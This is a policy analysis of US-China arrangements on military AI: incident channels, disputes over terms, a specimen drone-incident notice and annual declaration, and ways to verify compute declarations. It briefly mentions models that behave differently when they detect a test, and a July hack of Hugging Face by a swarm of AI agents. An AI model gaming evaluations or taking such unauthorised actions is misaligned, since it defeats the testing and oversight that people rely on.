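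The two militaries may soon have another agreement. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's single sentence on the memorandum does not mention AI. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks (Церковный, 2026, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*). Negotiators hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Neither government appears to have announced a signature since.

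### From Geneva to Beijing

The November 2023 summit in California also led to the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Neither delegation appears to have included anyone from its country's defence ministry. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

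The two governments made their most specific commitment so far six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account, which Lonergan quotes. The Chinese government published the same point. American officials had publicly asked China for such a statement that spring. Neither side probably had to give up much to agree, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision.

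The statement is also narrow. It does not cover conventional weapons, or the use of AI to detect an attack and advise a president about it. A president who acted on an AI system's false warning would still be in control of the decision. Neither government agreed to show how its nuclear command works, so each has to trust the other to keep the commitment.

No further official talks on AI seem to have taken place for more than two years. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and visited Beijing in May 2026. It is a little unclear how far the two governments got on AI there. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, weighed the "uncertain promise" of newly announced channels for consultation and dialogue. According to Lim and Kok, the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Asia Times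 (2026) credits Reuters with the first report of planned talks, on 21 July.

### The two texts of September 2026

The talks resumed on 20 September in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. He said the purpose was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

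China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). AI was therefore one subject in a round of trade talks that also covered tariffs and investment.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at the White House later that week, and each government published its own account. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua carried the Chinese list. The two accounts have nearly the same passages on AI.

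| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

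The difference in names is more interesting than the differences in timing, which are trivial. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. Xi may have politely accepted the term for American use, or the White House may have overstated what he said. Either way, an American description of what Xi agreed to in conversation is weaker evidence than a sentence that both governments have published.

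In its separate account of the leaders' meeting, China says they also discussed how to prevent the misuse of AI, and affirms that AI "must be kept under human control". But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Neither text defines an incident. Officials' later remarks suggest that they have in mind incidents involving commercial AI models, which would fit events of the summer such as the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident. It added that no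 public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Chinese expectations were similar. A commentary account linked to the state broadcaster (玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*) spoke to people close to the talks and set out what the November exchange might cover. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one side failed to report. The topics listed did not include weapons. The article also proposed placing the talks in a broader framework with more countries.

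If an American drone ship rammed a Chinese vessel, it is unclear whether anyone would use the new AI channel. The telephone link and the 2014 rules would be the more obvious choice, but those rules depend on someone on the bridge being able to answer the radio. Officials at the AI channel might understand the software better but have no authority over the ship.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the notification system could become the first American-Chinese mechanism designed for AI crises, and that it could work without strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed that it was easily achievable but wondered whether the two governments would use it effectively, a reasonable question given the history of the telephone link. Harjani also noted that private companies were not part of the arrangement,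 although they build the models and would often be the first to know about a failure.

### Shenzhen and the missing text

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

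The main news about military AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in an interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his remarks at length.

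These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of one truck over another, whereas "major military actions" might require a human only to order the campaign and leave that choice to the drone. Bessent also did not say what involvement means. The word covers both an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds and one who spends an hour checking each target. The United States and China could both keep their present systems and say they were honouring the agreement.

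The public evidence for this understanding comes from Bessent's interview, and AsiaOne cites no written text that contains it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work. Xi plausibly said something close to what Bessent described, since Chinese statements had been calling for human control of AI for months. But "AI must be kept under human control" is a general principle, whereas a rule about military operations is something a rival could accuse China of breaking. Until Beijing publishes such a rule, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains the firmer agreement, although it covers much less.

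It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. But on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, and neither government seems to have reported a working session since. The leaders' conversation is unlikely to have settled how quickly to report an incident. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

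Bessent and He are the most senior officials publicly associated with the dialogue, and neither government has said that its defence ministry takes part. This helps because the American law restricting what the Pentagon may discuss with the PLA does not apply to Treasury officials, and the two men already meet often about trade. But neither man runs a weapons programme or can order a general to explain an accident. The connection with trade also means that commercial disputes could disrupt the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. The leaders met anyway, which is mildly encouraging.

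George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that more sensitive subjects, such as AI in weapons, could come up in later meetings once the two sides trusted each other more. No published agenda includes such discussions, though the two governments may be planning them.

### Information about research

No public evidence shows that American and Chinese officials have used any of these channels to exchange information about military research of any kind, including AI. The maritime talks concern how ships and aircraft behave, and the telephone link is for urgent matters and conversations between senior leaders. The 2014 annex on policy and strategy comes closest to covering such exchanges, since either side could use it to describe a new policy on autonomous weapons. But a policy is usually public by the time it reaches a white paper.

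China's advance notice of a missile launch in September 2024 came closer to what an exchange on research would need. China told the United States before firing an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific, its first such launch over the open ocean in more than four decades. The Pentagon welcomed the notice and said it would like a regular arrangement. China called the launch routine training, so it was probably not a development test. Still, Beijing gave notice of a sensitive launch although no treaty with Washington required it. American sensors would have detected the missile anyway, so the notice mainly reduced the risk that the United States would misread the launch. Satellites cannot see a trial of targeting software, so a government that kept quiet about one would run less risk of alarming its rival.

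The most promising opening is in Bessent's speech of 10 November, in which he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Testing procedures are among the safer things to disclose, and some of these models end up in military systems, as Claude did in Maven. American and Chinese officials could therefore learn something about the software in each other's weapons without discussing the weapons themselves. They would not learn how either military tests a model after connecting it to sensors, maps and firing units.

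## Drafting an exchange between the two militaries

The American and Chinese militaries have no public draft agreement on exchanging information about AI research. Anyone drafting one will have to define its terms, choose which subjects it covers, decide who speaks for each side and how often, set a format for the reports, and specify what happens if one side stops responding. Scholars have proposed answers since 2020, and governments have decades of experience with similar exchanges about warships, armies and biological research.

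### Six years of proposals

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney proposed in 2020 that the leading AI countries use confidence-building measures to make their military AI research more transparent. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts, they wanted governments to start talking while their investments in AI were still at an early stage. Horowitz and Paul Scharre turned the idea into a list of measures a year later, in the paper on stability from CNAS (2021). Governments and scholars have since tried some of them:

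- Human control of nuclear weapons: Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024.
- Shared norms: the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023. Stokes and Remler of CNAS count 54 other supporters, but China is not one of them.
- Unofficial talks: Brookings and Tsinghua had already begun these in 2019, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS.
- Openness about testing: the Pentagon publishes its general rules, but the two militaries are not known to have exchanged anything on the subject.
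- An agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft, modelled on a 1972 naval agreement: nobody has negotiated one. The incident channel of September 2026 comes closest, though its published terms do not mention weapons.
- Markings to identify autonomous craft, and areas they would stay out of: the two governments have agreed on neither.

Lonergan argues that the new dialogue should be judged as a confidence-building measure, since it would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. That makes it easier to accept for two governments that want a military advantage from AI and worry about losing control of a crisis. It also means that nobody should expect an exchange to end the competition. A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute argues that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on many such measures despite having no trust in each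 other, in response to the common objection that the United States and China distrust each other too much.

### Agreeing on words

The most detailed work on terminology comes from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. It shows how easily two governments could sign the same text in good faith and understand it differently.

If each side promised to report its tests of "autonomous weapons", what it had to report would depend on how the term was defined. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), compiled by the American participants, uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A drone that hunts for enemy radars would count, even if an operator could call it back. The Chinese participants' list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), follows a 2022 Chinese government paper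 that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, operates without human control for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the situation or target, and learns in ways that people cannot predict.

The radar-hunting drone does not count as unacceptable under this test, because its operator can recall it. Few generals would want a weapon they could not turn off, so if the text used the Chinese category, both countries could truthfully report nothing for years.

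"Meaningful human control" is no safer, because the two glossaries define it differently. The American glossary requires operators to make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a tested weapon. The Chinese glossary calls it a scholars' phrase with no official military standing, and defines it as a person confirming critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. The Chinese definition is stricter in one respect, because under the American one an informed operator might release a weapon that then picks its own target. The Pentagon's own rule instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

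Work on the glossaries has been slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The result is a set of parallel lists with no official authority, although Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who takes part in the talks, has called it a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the point was partly "understanding why we define things differently". That is useful for scholars, but a duty officer dealing with a missing drone needs each term to have one agreed meaning.

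A drafter could avoid most of the disputed terms by describing events that an officer can recognise, such as an uncrewed aircraft leaving its assigned area. This would also clarify which incidents the exchange covers. Lonergan notes that Beijing worries about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so a bare reference to "AI incidents" might cover a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material, which the Pentagon would have no reason to report.

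### Choosing the subjects

In the Brookings article by Xiao and three colleagues, Melanie Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government decision starts it, an AI-enabled system acts, the action does damage, and the injured country responds. That response may involve more AI-enabled systems, which can also fail. Exchanging testing practices is meant to help in the first phase, and an incident notice is meant to affect the last.

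Sisson offers three ways to decide which dangers to tackle first. Governments could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao replies that nobody has enough data on military AI failures to calculate the probabilities, and prefers to start with mature systems while watching for newer ones that might suddenly enter service. This seems right for a first text, because drone ships and targeting software already exist and officers can describe how they might fail without speculating about future inventions.

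Kahl's reply contains the fullest list of subjects. It includes a shared classification of failures, an exchange of testing principles and procedures "(not code)", and advance notice of drone-swarm exercises, with a report afterwards on the safety lessons. Kahl also proposes that the two sides agree on ways to authenticate official messages, because AI can now imitate a general's voice. Under the proposal, a human would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters.

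Kahl also points out that outside observers cannot reliably tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. If only AI failures required a notice, the other side could not tell when one was missing, and each notice would reveal which craft contained AI. It would be simpler to require a notice whenever any uncrewed craft strays, whatever the cause.

Xiao suggests that each side first name the areas where cooperation is impossible, and then resist adding more. The subjects in section 1201 are an obvious starting list for the Pentagon.

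### Who speaks, and how often

Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose the most complete structure. In their proposed dialogue, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after an incident. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and its subgroups would bring in technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and companies on both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels would handle physical military AI systems, such as drones.

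This gets a report of a stray drone to officers who can act on it. It is less clear where to send a report of a military AI agent that breaks into the wrong computer network. The cybersecurity specialists would understand the event, but the affected country might treat it as an attack and expect to hear from a general.

In their Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander are more concerned about sending the wrong people. They blame the poor results of the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which let the discussion drift into trade and politics. The contrast may have been less sharp than they suggest, since White House and State Department officials led the American team. The same problem could easily recur in a military exchange. The PLA's foreign contacts go through the Central Military Commission's Office for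 International Military Cooperation, while a different department oversees weapons development, so an American test engineer could end up meeting Chinese officers who have never seen a test report.

Companies would have to help too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the American government draw on the expertise of the leading AI developers while staying alert to their commercial interests. Companies should probably help prepare a military declaration but not attend the meeting itself, since a supplier has a strong incentive to describe its own software as reliable.

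The Lowy Institute's *US–China strategic stability doesn’t reach the water* points out that the renewed military channels exclude the coast guards and American allies most likely to be involved in an incident at sea. For example, a Chinese coast guard ship might find an American drone before the Chinese navy did.

Different kinds of information would need different schedules. Spending and approval rules change slowly, so a yearly declaration is enough. Targeting software may change every 90 days, so a yearly description would be out of date by the time it arrived. Incident notices have to go out within minutes.

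### How older exchanges turned out

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft had, by common estimates, more than 100 dangerous encounters a year. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. The navies exchange information about collisions through naval attachés, and their officers meet every year to review what went wrong. Encounters fell to about 40 a year within a few years, though relations had also improved. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement worked best for encounters that neither navy wanted. It did not prevent a deliberate one in 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

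It did not require either navy to explain how its equipment worked. The Vienna Document calls for much more disclosure. Since 1990 the participating states, now 57 countries across Europe, Central Asia and North America, have agreed to exchange information every December on their forces, major weapons and plans for deploying new ones. They give at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more. A country that fields a new type of major weapon has to show it to the others within a year, but by then the research is over.

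Nearly all of them filed their data each year until relations collapsed. Even before that, some governments used gaps in the rules. A country doesn't have to notify others before an exercise if its own troops had no warning of it, and Russia held many large "snap" exercises. For its Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia declared 12,700 troops, just short of the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers from every participating state. Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain its troops near the border. Russia did not reply within the required 48 hours, and it invaded later that month. It stopped sending its annual data the following year.

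An exchange can also fail because governments stop taking part, as many did with the UN's report on military expenditures. Since 1981 governments have been able to report their spending each year on a standard form, which includes a heading for research and development. Participation peaked at 81 countries in 2002 and dropped to around 40 or fewer in the late 2010s, about a fifth of the UN's members. Some governments thought the figures too sensitive, but many didn't report because the form took work, their budgets were already public, and nobody seemed to use the answers.

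The closest precedent for declaring military research is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Its members agreed in 1986 to make annual declarations, and in 1991 added a form on biological defence research, covering its aims, funding, contractors and sites. For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members filed anything in a given year, though the share has since risen above half. Ministries with few staff struggled to collect the information, and members faced no consequences for not filing.

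A false or incomplete declaration could be worse than a missing one. The Soviet Union began filing declarations in 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted in 1992. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, that the United States had not declared. Washington considered the work defensive and legal, but a suspicious reader in Moscow or Beijing had less reason to think so.

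The United States and China have enough officials to prepare declarations, so they are less likely than small countries were to stop because of fatigue. They are more likely to stop because of a political quarrel, or to keep sending declarations that omit the most important information.

### A notice about a stray drone

Qi Haotian, writing in the CISS collection, wants an incident channel to be used only to establish whether an anomaly is real, contained, spreading or faked, leaving blame for later. The first message would give the time, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who or what caused the event, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. Qi's list is meant for AI incidents of all kinds, so a notice about a drone needs a few more details.

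Suppose an American surveillance drone over the western Pacific turns towards a Chinese ship because of a software fault. It flies at 180 knots, or three nautical miles a minute, and the ship is 120 miles away. If both militaries have agreed to give notice before a stray craft comes within 50 miles, the Americans have 70 miles of flight, or about 23 minutes. An invented notice might read:

> **To:** duty officer, PLA Southern Theatre Command. **Sent:** 03:00 UTC. **Authentication code:** [agreed code]  
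> **Event:** An uncrewed US surveillance aircraft left its assigned area at 02:47 UTC. Nobody ordered this.  
> **Position at 02:58:** [coordinates], heading west at 180 knots, altitude 20,000 feet. Fuel for about four hours.  
> **Weapons:** None.  
> **Control:** We can see the aircraft's position, but it is not responding to commands.  
> **Cause:** Probably a software fault (moderate confidence). We have not ruled out false navigation signals.  
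> **Our other forces:** One unarmed search aircraft will take off at 03:15 and follow at a distance. No other unit is moving because of this event.  
> **Request:** Please keep clear, and contact us before acting against the aircraft.  
> **Next message:** 03:30, or sooner if the aircraft responds.

The message is sent 13 minutes after the drone strays and about ten minutes before the drone crosses the 50-mile line. This timing is possible only if one operational command writes directly to another. If the notice first needed approval from the Treasury Department, it would probably arrive later than the drone.

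The notice omits the drone's model, its mission and its sensors, because the Chinese ship does not need them to stay safe. It also leaves out the software version and the exact fault, which might show an adversary how to send other drones off course. It gives the coordinates without identifying whose waters they are in, because the two governments would disagree and the argument could delay a reply.

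The line about other forces is meant to prevent a misreading. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. An unexplained search aircraft following an unexplained drone could easily cause the same misunderstanding.

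Admitting that the drone is unarmed and out of control makes capturing it more tempting. In 2016, a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone, which was kept for five days. A drafter could add a promise to return stray craft unopened, though neither side would count on it if the craft were valuable. A navy might also prefer destroying a secret drone to announcing where it was heading. The commitment would therefore be most credible for ordinary surveillance craft.

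Lawyers in both countries could clear the blank form beforehand. The American officer would then only have to fill it in, without deciding on the spot whether section 1201 allowed the conversation. A later report could give the cause in a sentence or two once engineers had fixed the problem.

### A one-page annual declaration

A declaration about research is more sensitive than an incident notice. The entries below are invented examples of what either government might be willing to sign.

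| Entry | Specimen text | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and testing of AI-enabled military systems, including software updates to systems in service. Omits some classified programmes. | The number of omitted programmes, which would hint at the size of the secret effort |
| Spending | Between $10 billion and $15 billion, more than last year. | Exact figures and budget lines, because a sudden jump in one line could point to a breakthrough |
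| Purposes | Mostly intelligence analysis and logistics. Fastest growth in uncrewed vessels. | Project names, contractors and sites, which would help spies and hackers |
| Approval | Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. | Past decisions, because the reasons for them would describe the weapons |
| Testing | We hold live trials before first use and repeat safety tests after any update that affects targeting. The head of testing can delay fielding. | Scores and test conditions, which would show a rival where the system is weak |
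| Incidents | Faults stopped three trials. We sent one notice to the other side. | Technical causes, until engineers have fixed them |
| Questions | The other side may send five questions by 1 June. We will answer or decline by 1 September. | Any right to inspect, which would need a separate agreement |

The first entry, which admits that the declaration is incomplete, is the most awkward because diplomats dislike making such admissions. But without one, the other government may learn of an omission from a newspaper, as happened with the biological declarations. If the declaration admits that it is incomplete, a newly exposed secret programme would not by itself prove bad faith. However, the admission would also make the declaration easier to dismiss, and a government could use it to justify leaving out nearly everything.

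The entries would be harder for China to provide than for the United States. The approval entry resembles the Pentagon's published rule on autonomous weapons, which requires senior review at both stages for certain systems, so Beijing would learn nothing from the American version. China's papers on military AI set out principles, so China would be disclosing something new if it described which officials approve what. The spending entry would be harder still for China. Its 2019 defence white paper gave a single figure for equipment spending in 2017, about 429 billion yuan, which combined development and testing with purchases and repairs. China might accept a wide band even if it would not give an exact number, but the band would be of little use unless both countries counted the same things.

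The page would become more useful over several years, as readers noticed what had changed, though sceptics could fairly call it bland. If the testing entry stopped mentioning live trials one year, for example, somebody could ask why. The five questions may therefore be worth more than the other entries. The UN spending form went into a database, whereas officers at the Incidents at Sea reviews met in person with people who had read their reports.

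Instead of negotiating a treaty, the two militaries could add an AI annex to their 2014 memorandum on major military activities. An annex would be quick and would need no vote in the US Senate, but either government could abandon it just as quickly. The exchange could also begin without agreed forms. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October 2026. This would start with a little information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time.

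### When one side stops answering

China has suspended military talks several times, and Russia ignored the Vienna Document when it mattered most. No clause can make a government reply, but a drafter can limit the harm done when a government doesn't.

As a precaution, the text could leave incident notices off the list of contacts that a suspension covers. If China cancelled the yearly review over an arms sale to Taiwan, the duty officers would still exchange notices. China might accept separating the notices from the meetings, because it kept the telephone link when it cancelled other contacts in 2022, though it later refused the American call about the balloon.

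Regular test messages would do more. American and Soviet operators tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour, day and night. If one military stopped answering, a daily test would reveal it by the next morning. Otherwise, an American officer might find out only after reporting a stray drone. Daily tests would also get the operators on each side used to answering, and a government that wanted them to stop would have to order them to.

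The text should also name a second contact, perhaps the defence attaché, for any notice not acknowledged within ten minutes. The sender would keep transmitting either way, because the notice is meant to stop the other side from shooting.

Declarations are different, because a government that sends one and receives nothing may feel cheated. MacCarthy and Schonander favour what Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls a "parallel" approach, in which neither side makes its actions depend on the other's. Each shares its methods because it expects to benefit. This suits testing practices and material the United States already publishes. It would be hard to defend in Congress for the spending and incident entries, because an American official would have to explain why Beijing was getting a report and sending none. The two sides could instead exchange sealed copies of those entries on the same day, and cancel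 that year's exchange if either side failed to bring its copy. They could also announce each year whether the exchange had taken place, without publishing the contents, so that a missed year would at least attract some attention.

### Whether to begin with civilian AI

Many specialists would leave the militaries out at first. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) recommends starting with testing and evaluation standards, mainly for civilian AI, because negotiators would speak more candidly if security were not under discussion. It adds that military AI systems are rare compared with civilian ones. MacCarthy and Schonander also favor a short list of technical risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and unreliable models. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS see the clearest chance of early cooperation in preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists. James Lewis,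 who has negotiated with China, told the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for now and that standards and guidelines were more realistic.

They have good reasons, since Washington and Beijing both fear that a terrorist could use an AI-designed pathogen, and they can discuss that threat without revealing any of their own weapons. Some technical lessons would also carry over to military systems. Sheehan mentioned the problem of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test, which would be as serious in military targeting as in commercial software.

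Talks on a civilian agenda can go on for years without reaching military AI. The officials who attend have no authority over weapons, and each success gives them a reason to avoid a harder subject that could endanger the talks. The claim that military AI is rare is also out of date, since more than 100,000 people use Maven alone. Both governments fear terrorists, but that doesn't help either one learn whether the other tests its drone ships properly.

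Stokes and Remler at CNAS reverse the usual order by calling military AI the most tractable subject. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, they argue, whereas they compete over commercial AI and disagree about the use of AI in surveillance. They suggest that experts first work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also says that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than those in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The 2024 nuclear statement gives this view some support. But the two governments have shared an interest in avoiding war for decades, and this has not ensured that they answer each other's calls in a crisis.

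"Military AI" may be too broad a category for this argument. The drone notice requires no sharing of research secrets and could go through channels that both militaries already have, so there is little reason for it to wait for the civilian talks, though the annual declaration probably has to. Between those two steps, the exchange on model testing that Bessent expects could include one military question that either side could answer in general terms: who retests a commercial model after the armed forces have connected it to a weapon?

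## Checking that declarations are true

If the United States and China exchanged annual declarations about military AI, how well each could check the other's would depend on the kind of claim. The size and location of a large computing site are the easiest to check because such a site is hard to hide. It is harder to verify how much computing a military did there, and harder still to verify that its software passed a particular test. A rule that a human must approve each strike may also be hard to check, because compliance may depend on a few lines of code and the habits of staff in one operations room. A claim that some programme does not exist may be impossible to confirm.

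Most published work on checking AI agreements concerns the largest general-purpose models, not weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists four things an inspector has to establish: that a government used its declared chips as it said, that the resulting models have the properties it promised, that those chips were not used for any other large computation, and that there are no hidden chips. A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch 90% of false test results but only 20% of hidden sites, it would hide a site and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

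Their methods cover only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and a drone's software for recognising vehicles is one such use. Many of the checks described below therefore work better for declarations about a country's computing power than for those about its weapons.

### Seeing a computing site from space

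Satellite images are cheap, and nobody needs permission to take them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. When each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can pick out a data centre's main hall, electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Repeated images show when construction began and roughly when it ended.

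The research group Epoch AI used such images in November 2026 to compare Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they reached their figure for Horinger:

1. They set aside one of the site's three zones, because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings remained.
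2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that these buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They looked for signs of use. Coloured blurs on some fans meant that the blades were turning, and vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. They concluded that three buildings were running.
4. No satellite can see the chips, so they inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
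5. They converted the total into H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000.

The estimate's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger was put at about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, an American site. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed 1,475,000 H100-equivalents for that site, which lowers Horinger's figure to 5.5%. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

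The method can therefore show who is far ahead, but it would be poor at checking a declaration, because Huawei could declare either 60,000 or 120,000 and both would fit the estimate. It also relies on information that a government could falsify. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page shows that the estimate assumes about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district.

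Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes other errors. The group once mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated a Microsoft site's power capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

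The US and Chinese governments have better satellites than Epoch AI can hire, and could narrow some of these ranges. But sharper images would not show who was renting a building, since the rooftop fans at Horinger would look the same if the tenant were the PLA.

### Counting chips and computing time

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few factories make advanced chips and several small sites can work together as one large one. Factories would number each chip, and a register would record every sale and move. Inspectors would visit declared sites, compare the chips with the register, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removed chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar register with random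 audits.

This would reveal chips that had gone missing from a declared site. It would miss smuggled chips and many that companies sold before the register began. Huawei's chips are also a difficulty because Beijing would control their production records. Inspectors also need the host government's consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, works by consent and cannot enforce its findings alone. Governments are most likely to refuse inspections of military data centres.

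A chip could also let inspectors check its location without entering the building. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. However, anyone who extracted the key could let a different machine answer from a less suspicious location.

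Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they were used for, and Baker and colleagues suggest a kind of bookkeeping to do this. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The owner declares jobs that add up to nearly all of this. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared jobs on a computer they trust, to see whether the results match, and use power meters to check that the chips did not work harder than the jobs required. If the meters were off by 5%, about 1.1 million chip-hours could go unnoticed, equivalent to 500 chips running for the whole 90 days. That error is small if the concern is the next very large model, but 500 chips are probably plenty for training a model to recognise vehicles.

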